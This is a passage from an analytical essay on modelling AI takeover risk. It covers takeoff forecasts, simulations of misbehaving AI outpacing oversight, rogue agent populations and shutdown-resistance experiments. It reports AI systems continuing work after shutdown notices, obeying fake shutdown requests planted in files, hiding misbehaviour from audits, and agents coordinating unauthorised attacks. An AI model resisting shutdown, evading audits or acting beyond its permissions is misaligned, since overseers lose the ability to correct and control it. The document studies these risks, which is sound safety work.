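Critics worry that readers will treat the equations themselves as evidence. In the forum discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a related model from the research group Forethought, a commenter objected that half the inputs to one important estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies. Kokotajlo and Lifland are fairly open about this problem. They publish their model so that other people can change the guesses, which is the sort of thing Cowen asks for in his modest demand.

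### How the forecasts have done

People can check forecasts of AI progress every few months, unlike forecasts of takeover. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own research. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that a scenario this specific was unlikely to come true in every detail. Their model at the time put the arrival of a superhuman programmer in 2027 or 2028.

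The December 2025 model moved that date three to five years later. Most of the change came from correcting the old model, and little from events since. Of a five-year delay, about two years came from giving less weight to the help AI would provide before programming was fully automated. The forecasters found that they had implicitly assumed software research doesn't get harder, which amounts to setting b to 0 in the growth equation. They had also made a programming error. Slower growth in chips and staff, the need for computing power in experiments, and new estimates of other inputs each added about a year.

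Lifland had suspected that the old model was missing something. It gave a median of December 2028, but his own forecast was 2030.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecasts earlier in response to new evidence. Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had released an improved set of tests, and new systems had kept up the fast trend of the previous two years. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by the new system Claude Opus 4.6, he also made a judgement about what the measurements meant, lowering the time horizon he thought full automation required from three years to one.

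By August 2026, AI Futures Project had added two more ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19 times the original speed, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

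The starting point is hard to measure, though. One METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which is probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of about 4 times. With the other two guesses unchanged, raising the speed-up from 1.04 to 4 moves the date from spring 2030 to autumn 2027.

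All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. However, he chose the inputs to all three himself, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have favoured answers they already believed. The August update shortened their timelines only slightly. It also lowered the forecast probability of very fast takeoffs, because the model now includes the time needed to train a new system, the same delay that Ord emphasises. The forecasters judged that progress had been running at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

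METR's measurements fit the faster rate. Tadepalli reports that on METR's improved set of tests, the longest time horizon doubled every 196 days on average from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days (about 4.3 months) from 2023 onwards. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. If that rate continued, by mid-2028 AI systems would be able to complete tasks that take human experts several months.

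Both recent doubling times are shorter than Kokotajlo's earlier figure of 5.5 months, which supports his decision to expect faster doubling. They are weaker evidence of when AI will automate research, because nobody knows what time horizon that would take. A system also either completes or fails each of METR's tasks, whereas much of a researcher's work is deciding which questions are worth asking.

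Other forecasters have underestimated the pace. Tom Davidson, Eth's co-author, had earlier built a model of takeoff that, with the inputs he chose, predicted that AI would be able to do almost everything in 2040. AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 that computing power and algorithms had since improved faster than he expected, and that the same model with updated data gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Planned Obsolescence's January forecast of time horizons already looked too cautious in early March (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

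These are only two cases, and *AI 2027* erred in the other direction, but they give some reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress that rest on a feeling that such things take longer than people think. The two cases don't test whether machines would seek power or whether people would fail to stop them, the questions on which the superforecasters differed most from Carlsmith.

The record also does not test the value of r. Time horizons and revenue have grown quickly while people still directed most of the research and companies kept buying more chips. A takeoff driven by software alone would have to continue without people directing most of the research or companies adding chips. The forecasts that people can check are therefore good evidence about the run-up to takeoff, but only indirect evidence about the takeoff itself.

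### From takeoff to takeover

A takeoff forecast that turned out to be exactly right, including the date, would settle most of the first step of Carlsmith's argument, which is about whether machines can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. But the growth equation has no term for the machines' goals, so it predicts the same path for A whether all the artificial researchers are loyal to their operators or all are waiting for a chance to escape.

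Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI software, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI systems might become very good at making software more efficient, where they can check the results quickly, without becoming much better at persuading officials or running factories. A takeover would probably require some of those broader abilities.

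Speed does affect the later steps. Suppose that engineers discover a flaw in their systems' objectives just after the second doubling and need six months to correct it. In the first of the two cases above, the software is almost six times better by the time they finish, compared with only about one and a half times better in the second. The same mistake would be much harder to contain in the first case, because the engineers would have tested their correction on systems far weaker than the ones they now had to control.

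Automation could also make people less able to notice the flaw. Chan and colleagues argue that people who are less involved in AI research would have fewer chances to find problems and would gradually lose the expertise to fix them. They also argue that a misaligned system could sabotage the training of its successors, but they point out that AI could speed up safety research too. Which effect is larger depends on what research the AI does and whether people can trust the results, and the equation includes neither factor.

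*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists AI takeover as one of several dangers of a fast takeoff, alongside new weapons and a seizure of power by whoever controls the most advanced AI. AI takeover would still be possible if the takeoff stalled, because companies could reach very capable systems more slowly by adding chips. An r of 0.7 would therefore be a reason to expect more warning, but would not alone be a reason to think those systems would be safe.

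The forecasts also leave out people's reactions. Since August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead have made their dates conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. This is a sensible way to isolate the technical question, but the fifth step of the takeover argument depends on what people do once they see the danger, so forecasters also run tabletop exercises in which people play the governments and companies.

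## Simulations, and how rich a model of takeover must be

A modeller could add the machines' goals, people's reactions, companies, laws and power grids to the growth equation, but each addition makes the model harder to solve. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked how much a model must include to be useful for testing the argument that powerful AI would destroy humanity. They took no position on whether the argument is right.

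They start with an easier dispute. Alice has built a rocket and pointed it at the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss, because the Moon will have moved before the rocket gets there. To test Bob's argument, Alice and Bob need a model that includes the rocket's direction, the Moon's movement and the length of the journey. The model can be wrong about almost everything else. But if the Moon stands still in the model, the rocket hits it every time, and Alice learns nothing about Bob's objection.

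Even a model with all of these features may be inadequate, because conditions of this kind can only rule models out. For example, the Moon moves about one kilometre a second and has a radius of about 1,740 kilometres, so a rocket aimed at where the Moon's centre is at launch would still hit it after a journey of up to 29 minutes. A model that left out the Moon's size would wrongly predict a miss.

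### Goodhart's law taken to the extreme

Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a hospital rewards surgeons for their patients' survival rate, surgeons may refuse to operate on the sickest patients. Kovarik and colleagues consider an extreme version of the law, in which pursuing almost any specified goal far enough would lead to human extinction.

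This version doesn't specify how far a goal must be pursued before it becomes deadly. One goal might become deadly when pursued by a system slightly more capable than people, and another only when pursued by a system that nobody could build. Kovarik points out in *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* that someone could therefore accept the law and still doubt that AI is dangerous in practice.

The argument for the law has four premises, and each gives a condition that a model must meet:

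| Premise | What the model needs | A model that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify exactly what they value | Things that matter to people, such as being alive or happy, are not basic parts of the model | One in which the machine has an action called "help" and another called "harm" |
| A machine with a badly specified goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources | The machine can alter or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference venue full of objects that nobody can change |
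| Enough disruption would kill everyone | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A racing game in which the worst outcome is a crashed boat |
| Restrictions fail against a powerful enough machine | There is at least one way around a restriction | A copy of the Earth built inside the game Minecraft |

A model can meet the last condition in several ways. It might include other agents who respond flexibly to the machine, let the machine copy itself, or contain possibilities that the machine's designer doesn't know about. It might also make the restrictions on the machine part of the world that the machine can affect. A real lock is a restriction of this kind, unlike the chess rule that bishops move diagonally, which no sequence of moves can change.

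Kovarik and colleagues add that the modeller must have honestly tried to make the model accurate. Someone who made up the speed of the Moon could satisfy Bob's three requirements and still learn nothing about the rocket. A rigorous proof also requires a model that experts can solve, which means finding a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and proving that it is nearly optimal.

These conditions apply to extinction. In a takeover, people might survive but be unable to regain control, which is harder to represent. The modeller would have to specify who makes which decisions and what people could still reverse.

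### A gridworld, a strategy game and a simulated town

The table applies the conditions to a typical gridworld, to Diplomacy with skilled human players, and to Smallville. A gridworld is a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time, like those where Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins. Diplomacy is a board game in which players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other to capture territory. Smallville is a simulated town that researchers at Stanford and Google built in 2023, with a language model controlling each of its 25 residents.

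| Condition | Gridworld | Diplomacy | Smallville |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human values are not basic parts | No, the designer labels the good and bad squares | No, players win by counting the centres they hold | Partly, since no single number stands for a resident's happiness |
| The machine can dismantle almost anything | No | No | No, the buildings are indestructible |
| Humanity can die out | Only if the designer labels a square "extinction" | Only as a metaphor | No |
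| There are ways around restrictions | Usually not | Yes, through other players | Yes, through other residents |
| Honest attempt at accuracy about AI risk | No | No | No, it imitates everyday life |
| Experts can solve it | Yes | No | No |

A designer could easily add the missing outcome to a gridworld by labelling one square "extinction". The agent might then step on that square, but only because the designer put it there. Diplomacy has a similar problem. It is a perfectly accurate model of a game of Diplomacy, but nobody dies in that game. Someone who treats the loss of a country as the death of its people is using the game as a metaphor for war, and can no longer claim that the model is accurate.

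Experts can solve only one of the three, and it does worst on the other conditions. Kovarik and colleagues suspect this pattern is general, because each condition adds complexity. The real world meets every condition except the last, as would a perfect simulation of it. So if AI could cause extinction, there might be no model both rich enough to show how and simple enough for anyone to prove it. Testing the danger by experiment might require building the systems that cause it. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the risk may be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not it is real.

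If Kovarik and colleagues are right, the lack of a rigorous model is only weak evidence that AI is safe, because we would expect to lack one whether or not it is. It isn't evidence of danger either. But "invisible to science" overstates their finding, since much of science, including weather forecasting, proceeds without exact solutions. They accept that a model that meets every condition except solvability could still be useful for experiments.

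### Splitting the question into parts

Kovarik and colleagues also mention a possible solution, which is to divide the question into independent parts and study each with a manageable model. As an example, they cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that leaving some of people's preferences out of a machine's goal can be catastrophic when the machine makes the best possible use of limited resources.

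Suppose that people's welfare is the amount of medicine they have multiplied by the amount of clean water, and that the two compete for ten units of resources. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. A machine told only to produce medicine gradually takes resources away from water. At first this does little harm, since 6 × 4 = 24, but welfare then falls to 8 × 2 = 16, and to 10 × 0 = 0 once the machine has taken everything. If welfare were instead the sum of the two amounts, it would be 10 however the machine divided the resources, and leaving water out of the goal would do no harm.

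This model doesn't meet most of the conditions. Medicine and water are basic parts of it, and the machine faces no restrictions that it could get around. It still shows that an incomplete goal does the most damage when people can't replace what it leaves out, and economists have ways of measuring how far one good can replace another. So a single model must meet the conditions to test the whole argument, but a model of one premise needs only the features relevant to that premise.

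Studying the parts of the takeover argument separately is enough only if they don't affect each other much, and some clearly do. For instance, people use AI to supervise AI, so badly behaved systems could weaken the supervision meant to correct them. A simulation can include this feedback even when nobody can prove a theorem about it.

### The small model sent to Cowen

One reader built a small numerical model in response to Cowen's demand. In a comment on *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, the reader reported that the level of alignment in the model rises at first, then falls rapidly once AI systems are better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. The reader thought the model was too simple to be strong evidence and sent it to Cowen, who reportedly agreed that it was "cool, but not actual evidence".

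Cowen was right about that. The modeller determines how a model like this behaves by choosing how fast each quantity grows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that oversight starts at 10 and deception at 1, and that deception doubles every year. Deception overtakes oversight in the fifth year if oversight gains 2 points a year, and in the ninth if oversight grows by 50% a year. If oversight also doubles every year, deception never catches up. The arithmetic is correct in each case, but whether people lose control depends on growth rates that nobody has measured.

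*A basic economics-style model of AI existential risk*, which describes the market in which an AI can kill the other traders, has much the same weakness. Its author admits that adding the power to kill "feels almost like cheating".

### Simulating the race between misbehaviour and oversight

*Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, presents a much more developed simulation. It models the AI labour that goes into building new AI systems and divides it into cooperative and uncooperative work. Work counts as uncooperative if a sufficiently good audit would later flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to produce more misbehaviour in later systems.

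Uncooperative work comes from two sources. Cooperative systems and people produce some by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, and existing uncooperative work reproduces itself. Developers find and fix some of both. If we leave out human labour and assume that fixed work becomes cooperative, one generation's uncooperative share depends on the last:

new share = (1 − fraction fixed) × (leakage × cooperative share + uncooperative share)

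Suppose that 5% of the work is uncooperative, 6% of cooperative work leaks, and developers fix a quarter of all the misbehaviour. The next share is 0.75 × (0.06 × 0.95 + 0.05) = 8%. The share goes on rising, but eventually settles at about 15%. Other values give very different results:

| Leakage | Fraction fixed | Uncooperative share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 25% | 15% |
| 3% | 25% | 8% |
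| 6% | 50% | 6% |
| 6% | 10% | 35% |
| 6% | None | 100% |

Suppose that misbehaviour also weakens oversight, so that the fraction fixed starts at 25% and falls by half a percentage point for every percentage point of uncooperative work. The share of uncooperative work then no longer settles at 15% but keeps rising until it reaches 100%. Someone who studied oversight and misbehaviour separately, holding each constant while varying the other, would therefore miss the takeover. This is a serious problem for Kovarik and colleagues' solution, at least when the parts are as closely connected as these.

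EleutherAI's full model also includes human labour, a delay between finding a problem and fixing it, and the growing difficulty of monitoring more complex systems. It measures time by the growth of AI labour, so it doesn't require a forecast of how quickly AI will improve. With EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, although it says the exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

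The uncooperative share would stay below 10% if leakage were half the estimate, if uncooperative work were about 30% worse at reproducing itself, if developers put three times as much effort into monitoring, or if they fixed known problems about six times as fast. Even extremely fast repairs leave the share at about 8%, because developers can't fix problems they haven't found. Starting with a smaller uncooperative share makes no lasting difference, because the system drifts towards the same long-run level. Slightly worse parameter values lead to a full takeover.

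EleutherAI also ran the model many times with inputs drawn from ranges it considered plausible, and 35% of the runs ended well. To see how much people could learn from the misbehaviour they detect, it looked at the point in each run where AI contributes as much to AI research as people do. Of the runs in which people detected no more misbehaviour at that point than they do today, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of the runs in which they detected more. This implies that detected misbehaviour was no higher than today's in only about one run in five. For every good run, EleutherAI also found a bad one in which the level of detected misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good run's level indefinitely.

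The signal is more useful if misbehaviour rises suddenly, as it does in the scenario *AI 2027*. If audits catch only a tenth of uncooperative work and its true share jumps from 5% to 50%, the detected share jumps from 0.5% to 5%, which would be hard to miss. Uncooperative systems could develop better ways to hide, but they would need time, which they would have if misbehaviour rose slowly.

The central estimate of 25% depends heavily on the assumption, which EleutherAI calls crude, that all the misbehaviour audits find today reproduces itself in later systems. This is not yet true. If only a tenth did so, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%. The model also keeps leakage and misbehaviour's ability to reproduce constant, although EleutherAI expects both to change.

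The model is also least reliable at the point where a takeover would begin. Once uncooperative work was common, uncooperative systems might openly oppose the cooperative ones, and governments or companies might move money from building AI to controlling it. The model includes neither response. It simulates how a company might drift into danger under a fixed policy, and ends at roughly the point where Carlsmith asks whether people could still stop the machines.

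This is a poor model by the conditions in *Extinction Risks from AI*, because "cooperative" is one of its basic quantities and humanity can't die out in it. It is still more useful than the model sent to Cowen, because its equations connect leakage, reproduction and repair to measurements that auditors could take. People who disagree about the result can therefore say which measurement would change their minds.

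### Populations of agents

EleutherAI's model tracks shares of work, while *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models the number of misaligned agents operating without permission. That number rises when existing agents add others, and falls when people detect agents or shut them down, or when agents run out of resources.

If every agent acts alone, the size of the population doesn't matter. Suppose that each has a 10% chance of adding one more agent in a given period, and that 20% of agents are lost in the same period. The population shrinks by a tenth, whether it begins with ten agents or ten thousand. Crawley and Tanaka then suppose that agents work together, and that larger groups are more likely to succeed:

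chance of success = 1 − (1 − chance for a tested group) × (size / size of the tested group)^(−β)

Here β measures how much extra agents help. In the example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time, β is 0.035, and the agents need a 20% success rate to replace their losses. A population of 16 dies out, but a population above about 463 grows, even though its individual agents are no more capable. Ecologists call this pattern the strong Allee effect, in which animals that depend on each other die out if their population falls below a critical size. A safety test on 16 agents would therefore be falsely reassuring about a population of 1,000.

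Crawley and Tanaka make clear that the figure of 463 is an illustration, and it is extremely sensitive to β. The critical size falls to 86 if β is 0.07 and rises to about 13,400 if β is 0.0175. Researchers would struggle to distinguish 0.035 from 0.0175 with small tests, because a group of eight would succeed 7.8% of the time in one case and 8.9% in the other. They would need thousands of trials to detect the difference reliably.

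There could also be no critical size. Crawley and Tanaka assume that an agent's chance of being caught doesn't depend on how many others there are, but a larger group might be easier to notice. In their example, each doubling of the population raises the chance of success by at most 2.2 percentage points. If each doubling also raised the success rate the agents needed by 2.2 points or more, no population would be large enough to grow.

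Both quantities can be measured, at least in controlled settings. Crawley and Tanaka cite experiments in which success at reproducing software rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. But they found no published results for cybersecurity-related tasks with more than 16 agents, while OpenAI has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem. Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that any existing population is near a critical size.

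Their equation treats the population as a single average. *Agent-based models* track individuals, as Schelling did with his counters, and differences between individuals can matter. Suppose that half of all uncooperative systems leave 1.5 successors each, the other half leave 0.5, and successors inherit their parent's rate. The average is 1, so a model that used only that number would predict no growth. After five generations, however, the population would be almost four times its original size, because nearly all of it would descend from the more successful half. EleutherAI acknowledges that variation of this kind could greatly increase the risk of a takeover in its model.

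An agent-based model can represent this variation, but the modeller still writes the rules that the simulated systems follow. Researchers modelling a city can survey its residents, but nobody can survey AI systems that don't exist yet. An invented rule is no better supported when a thousand simulated systems follow it than when one does.

### Characters played by language models

Another approach is to let a language model decide what each character does. In a simulated town called Smallville, the researchers gave one resident the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. The residents passed on invitations in conversation, and five of them arrived at the right place and time, although nobody had written a rule about parties. A similar simulation could have some characters run an AI company or a government and others act as the AI systems.

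The two kinds of character would provide different evidence. When a language model plays a minister, it imitates a person based on its training text, so its behaviour would need checking against that of real ministers. The training text also includes a great deal of fiction about AI takeovers, so a dramatic ending might reflect only how such stories usually go. When a language model plays an AI system, its behaviour is a sample of what a real AI system does, although it may act differently in a role than it would in a real situation. The sample also covers only the current model, and a takeover would involve more capable ones.

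Adding more characters doesn't remove these problems. If one language model plays a hundred officials, they may all misjudge a danger in the same way, whereas real officials would bring different experience. Running the simulation a thousand times would show how often the language model produces a takeover story, but that frequency would estimate the probability of a real takeover only if the simulated officials and machines behaved like real ones.

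These simulations are more useful for discovering things a modeller wouldn't have thought to write down. If employees in a simulated company regularly ignored warnings because each assumed another department was dealing with them, investigators could look for the same failure in real companies. They would need evidence from those companies to support the hypothesis the simulation had suggested.

### People around a table

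In a tabletop exercise, people decide how the actors behave. The AI Futures Project runs exercises in which participants play governments, AI companies and the AI systems themselves as a crisis develops. It used such exercises, trend forecasts and expert feedback to write *AI 2027*. In Intelligence Rising, a similar game, teams lead rival countries and companies that are developing advanced AI, and facilitators decide the consequences of their choices. The facilitators have reported that races between the teams tend to be destabilising, and that good endings usually depend on cooperation.

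People can misunderstand a message, distrust an ally or find a compromise that the organisers of an exercise didn't foresee, and such behaviour is hard to put in an equation. An exercise with real officials could also reveal practical gaps, such as two agencies that each expect the other to order a shutdown. Finding such a gap would be useful even if the crisis in the exercise was unlikely, because the officials could immediately check whether it exists.

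The organisers still decide a great deal, including how capable the AI is, what its player wants and whether an attempted countermeasure works. Whether the players lose control may depend on whether the organisers rule that shutting down a data centre takes an hour or a month. Participants also know that the game is about AI takeover, so they will be looking out for one, and they know that nobody will lose an election or a job over their decisions. A person playing a superintelligent machine can't think of a strategy that is beyond human ability.

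For these reasons, the proportion of exercises that end in takeover is weak evidence of how likely takeover is. Comparisons between exercises could be more informative. Organisers could run the same crisis with similar groups, give a randomly chosen half of them an agreed plan for responding to warnings, and see whether that half responds sooner. The result would still be about people in a game, but it would depend less on how dangerous the organisers had made the machine, because both halves would face the same one.

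### What a prediction of takeover would need

Critics sometimes object that losing control of AI is too complicated to model. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* answers that epidemic curves, simple climate models and bank stress tests all reduce complicated systems to a few important quantities. That is a good reply to the claim that a useful model is impossible, but a *predictive simulation*, which is meant to forecast what the real system will do, has to meet a higher standard. Engineers can predict whether a new bridge will stand because they know the laws of mechanics, have measured the strength of steel, and can check their methods against thousands of earlier bridges.

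Some of the rules a takeover simulation needs are already known. Companies know exactly which calculations they use to train a system, who has permission to change it and how to turn it off, so they could simulate their own procedures in detail. But they can't tell from those calculations what goals or habits the training will produce. And nobody has reliable rules for how governments will respond to a warning, particularly when a forecast might change their response.

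Researchers could measure more of the parameters. EleutherAI proposes keeping old AI systems, along with records of how people used them, and re-examining them with each new generation of audits. If successive audits of one old system found misbehaviour in 2%, 3%, 3.6% and 3.9% of its tasks, and later audits stayed close to 4%, the true rate would probably be about 4%, and the first audit would have caught only half of the misbehaviour. Developers could use this to judge how much today's audits miss. So far, newer audits keep finding more misbehaviour in the same systems, and the figures haven't levelled off.

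Deception would make these measurements harder. EleutherAI argues that a system can more easily hide its misbehaviour from an audit than change the underlying rates at which misbehaviour leaks and spreads. That is plausible, but researchers have to estimate those rates from what audits find. If systems hide well enough, the equations could be correct but the estimated rates wrong. Old systems are a better source of data in this respect, because they can't adapt to audits invented after they were built.

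Accurate parameters don't guarantee that a model has the right structure either. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models people losing abilities as they come to depend on AI. It predicts a critical level of AI capability beyond which a small improvement causes a sudden, lasting loss of those abilities. Evidence supports the rates at which people lose skills, but nobody has shown that the critical level exists. The paper proposes long-term studies to look for a sudden drop, and for a slower recovery when people stop using AI. EleutherAI's equations need the same kind of test, because measuring today's leakage precisely wouldn't show that uncooperative work will reproduce itself as EleutherAI assumes.

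Past cases are the hardest to obtain. *Modeling p(doom) with TrojanGDP*, another reply to Cowen, looks for them in history. It estimates the danger from how much control people have over AI and how much they depend on it. For dependence, its author fitted a curve to a small set of historical slave revolts, replacing the enslaved share of the population with the share of GDP that AI produces:

chance of catastrophe if AI is misaligned = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6 × AI's share of GDP))

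This gives 23% when AI produces 30% of GDP and 92% when it produces 90%. But the curve doesn't fit the post's own examples. They include more than 250 revolts in the United States, in places where about 30% of people were enslaved, and none succeeded. If each had a 23% chance, about 58 should have succeeded. The author calls the data "incredibly sparse" and the estimates haphazard. The main problem is that enslaved people wanted their freedom, and a better fit wouldn't solve it. The model is supposed to help us find out, among other things, whether machines will want anything similar.

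Smaller events offer a closer comparison. In 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents created a message board, shared discoveries on it and coordinated unauthorised attacks on other organisations' systems. Investigators could record how such incidents begin, how far they spread before anyone notices and how long people take to stop them. They could then test whether a simulation built without those records matches them. EleutherAI has already found some support for one such prediction. Its mathematical model implies that newer audits will find more misbehaviour than older ones in the same system, and Anthropic's published reports on its own AI models show this happening.

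If a simulation matched what happened in small, contained incidents, that would support its account of such incidents, but even many of them cannot show how the first uncontained one would develop. A takeover might work differently, because a capable system could behave well until it expected to win, and because people who had contained many failures might have become either more skilled or more complacent.

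Of EleutherAI's three comparisons, the bank stress test is therefore the closest to what a takeover simulation could do now. A regulator specifies a severe recession and calculates whether each bank would survive it, without estimating how likely the recession is. An AI company could assume that leakage doubles, or that its audits miss half of what they now catch, and calculate whether its engineers would still find and fix problems faster than new ones appeared. It would need accurate measurements of its audits and repairs, but it wouldn't need data from a past takeover.

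## Experiments that test the models' assumptions

Researchers can test some of the formal models' assumptions on existing AI systems, though they can't stage a takeover. The chess robot resists its operator because it infers that it can't play once it is off, because its goal doesn't change, and because it values nothing that would hold it back. A researcher can give a real system a task, threaten to switch it off halfway through, and see whether it tries to prevent the shutdown. If it never does, the calculation describes that system badly. If it does, that is evidence that the system treats avoiding shutdown as a means to finishing its task, but the researcher still doesn't know whether its goals are stable or what it would do with more at stake.

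### A maths task with a shutdown notice

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish ran the best-known experiment of this kind, in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). As Thorstad describes it, they asked 13 leading models to solve a list of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, they showed each model a notice that the next use of the command would start a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

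Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown would do anything but interrupt it. When the models were told to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when it was also told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% only when the instructions gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

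These results support the assumption that a system given a goal will treat shutdown as an obstacle to it. They count against the assumption that the system has one fixed goal and nothing to weigh against it. GPT-5 went from resisting shutdown nearly always to never when the extra sentence was added, but a system that cared only about maths answers would have ignored that sentence.

### Finishing the task or staying alive

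Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. They used a stricter measure, counting the model as compliant only if its next action ran the command to shut it down. The model did this in 7% of 1,000 runs under the original instructions, and in 84% when they warned it that a shutdown notice might appear and told it to comply.

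In some of the remaining failures, the model ran no command because it mistook this for the way to accept shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda therefore told it that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, and it complied every time. The same instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini. Telling the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system made no difference. When the shutdown came after the models had submitted their answers, all three complied in every run, even without the clearer instructions.

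Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did. Gemini often wrote in its reasoning that the notice might be part of the puzzle. This is good evidence against a survival drive, but Schlatter and colleagues had attributed the resistance to unfinished tasks instead, and the chess robot has no survival drive. The models resisted shutdown when it would stop them from finishing the task and complied when it would not, as instrumental convergence predicts.

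Unclear wording also doesn't explain some of the original results. Rajamanoharan and Nanda didn't test Grok 4, the model that resisted most. Schlatter and colleagues found that resistance increased when they moved the instruction to comply from the user's message to the developer's, although models are supposed to give the developer's instructions more weight.

People still disagree about what follows if clear instructions work. Optimists think developers can tell a system in plain language that its users' wishes come before its task, and that more capable systems will understand this better. Pessimists reply that the successful instructions named the exact behaviour the researchers wanted to prevent, and that nobody can name every useful but unwanted action a capable system might think of. A general instruction that doesn't mention shutdown would test this disagreement better than another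 one that does.

### Shutdown requests in newer models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on a much wider range of work. Thornley, who proved the theorems about shutdown buttons, is a co-author. The researchers took recordings of AI agents doing programming work, cut them off at different points, inserted a shutdown request and noted what the model did next. The recordings came from two standard sets of test problems, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real developers' conversations. With 50 tasks from each source, six wordings of the request, ten points of interruption and seven models, they ran 63,000 tests.

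The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether its authorised operator had sent the request. Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the real conversations.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without giving the models any way to verify the request. In another experiment, they hid fake shutdown requests in files and data that the models read while working, and the right response was to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

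| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

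Without the check, models that usually obeyed genuine requests to stop also tended to obey fake ones. Gemini failed to stop for only 4% of genuine requests, but anyone able to insert a sentence into a file could usually have switched it off.

In the off-switch game, a robot defers because the human's decision is evidence about what it should do, so it should defer less when that evidence is less reliable. Most of the models did obey less when they couldn't verify the request. But this is a weak test of the game's assumption, because removing the check also removed the instructions about a trusted operator and a reminder attached to each request. In 77% of the failures without the check, the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay, so it may not have weighed the request.

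Doubt about who sent the request can't explain every failure. In the real conversations, 61% of the failures, or roughly 180 of 21,000 tests, came after the model had run a check confirming that the signature was genuine. In 12% to 26% of failures, depending on the source of the tasks, the model wrote that the task came first. Kimi, told to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This is means-end reasoning about the task, although Kimi seems to have misread the order to stop as a deadline. Such explanations may not reveal the real cause, and on SWE-bench the models gave none in just over half of the failures.

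ShutdownMod gave its models an official way to stop and no shutdown script to sabotage, so its low rates don't show that newer models are safer than the ones Schlatter and colleagues tested. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score. Thornley's theorems are about preventing such requests, so the experiment doesn't test their main prediction. It also covers only goals given in the models' instructions, whereas the takeover argument is mostly about goals acquired in training.

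### Reasoning about future training

The takeover argument usually assumes that an agent's goals are stable, and the bias towards keeping one's desires that Gallow describes is a reason to expect this. An agent can protect its goals from training only if it recognises that its behaviour might change those goals. Højmark and Newman's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) found that a model sometimes recognised this without being prompted to.

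Højmark and Newman, of the AI safety lab Apollo Research, read transcripts from routine tests of the language model GLM-5.3. The tests didn't mention training or future models, but the model occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its answers, so a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. When deciding what to do, it sometimes also considered what kind of agent to be in future.

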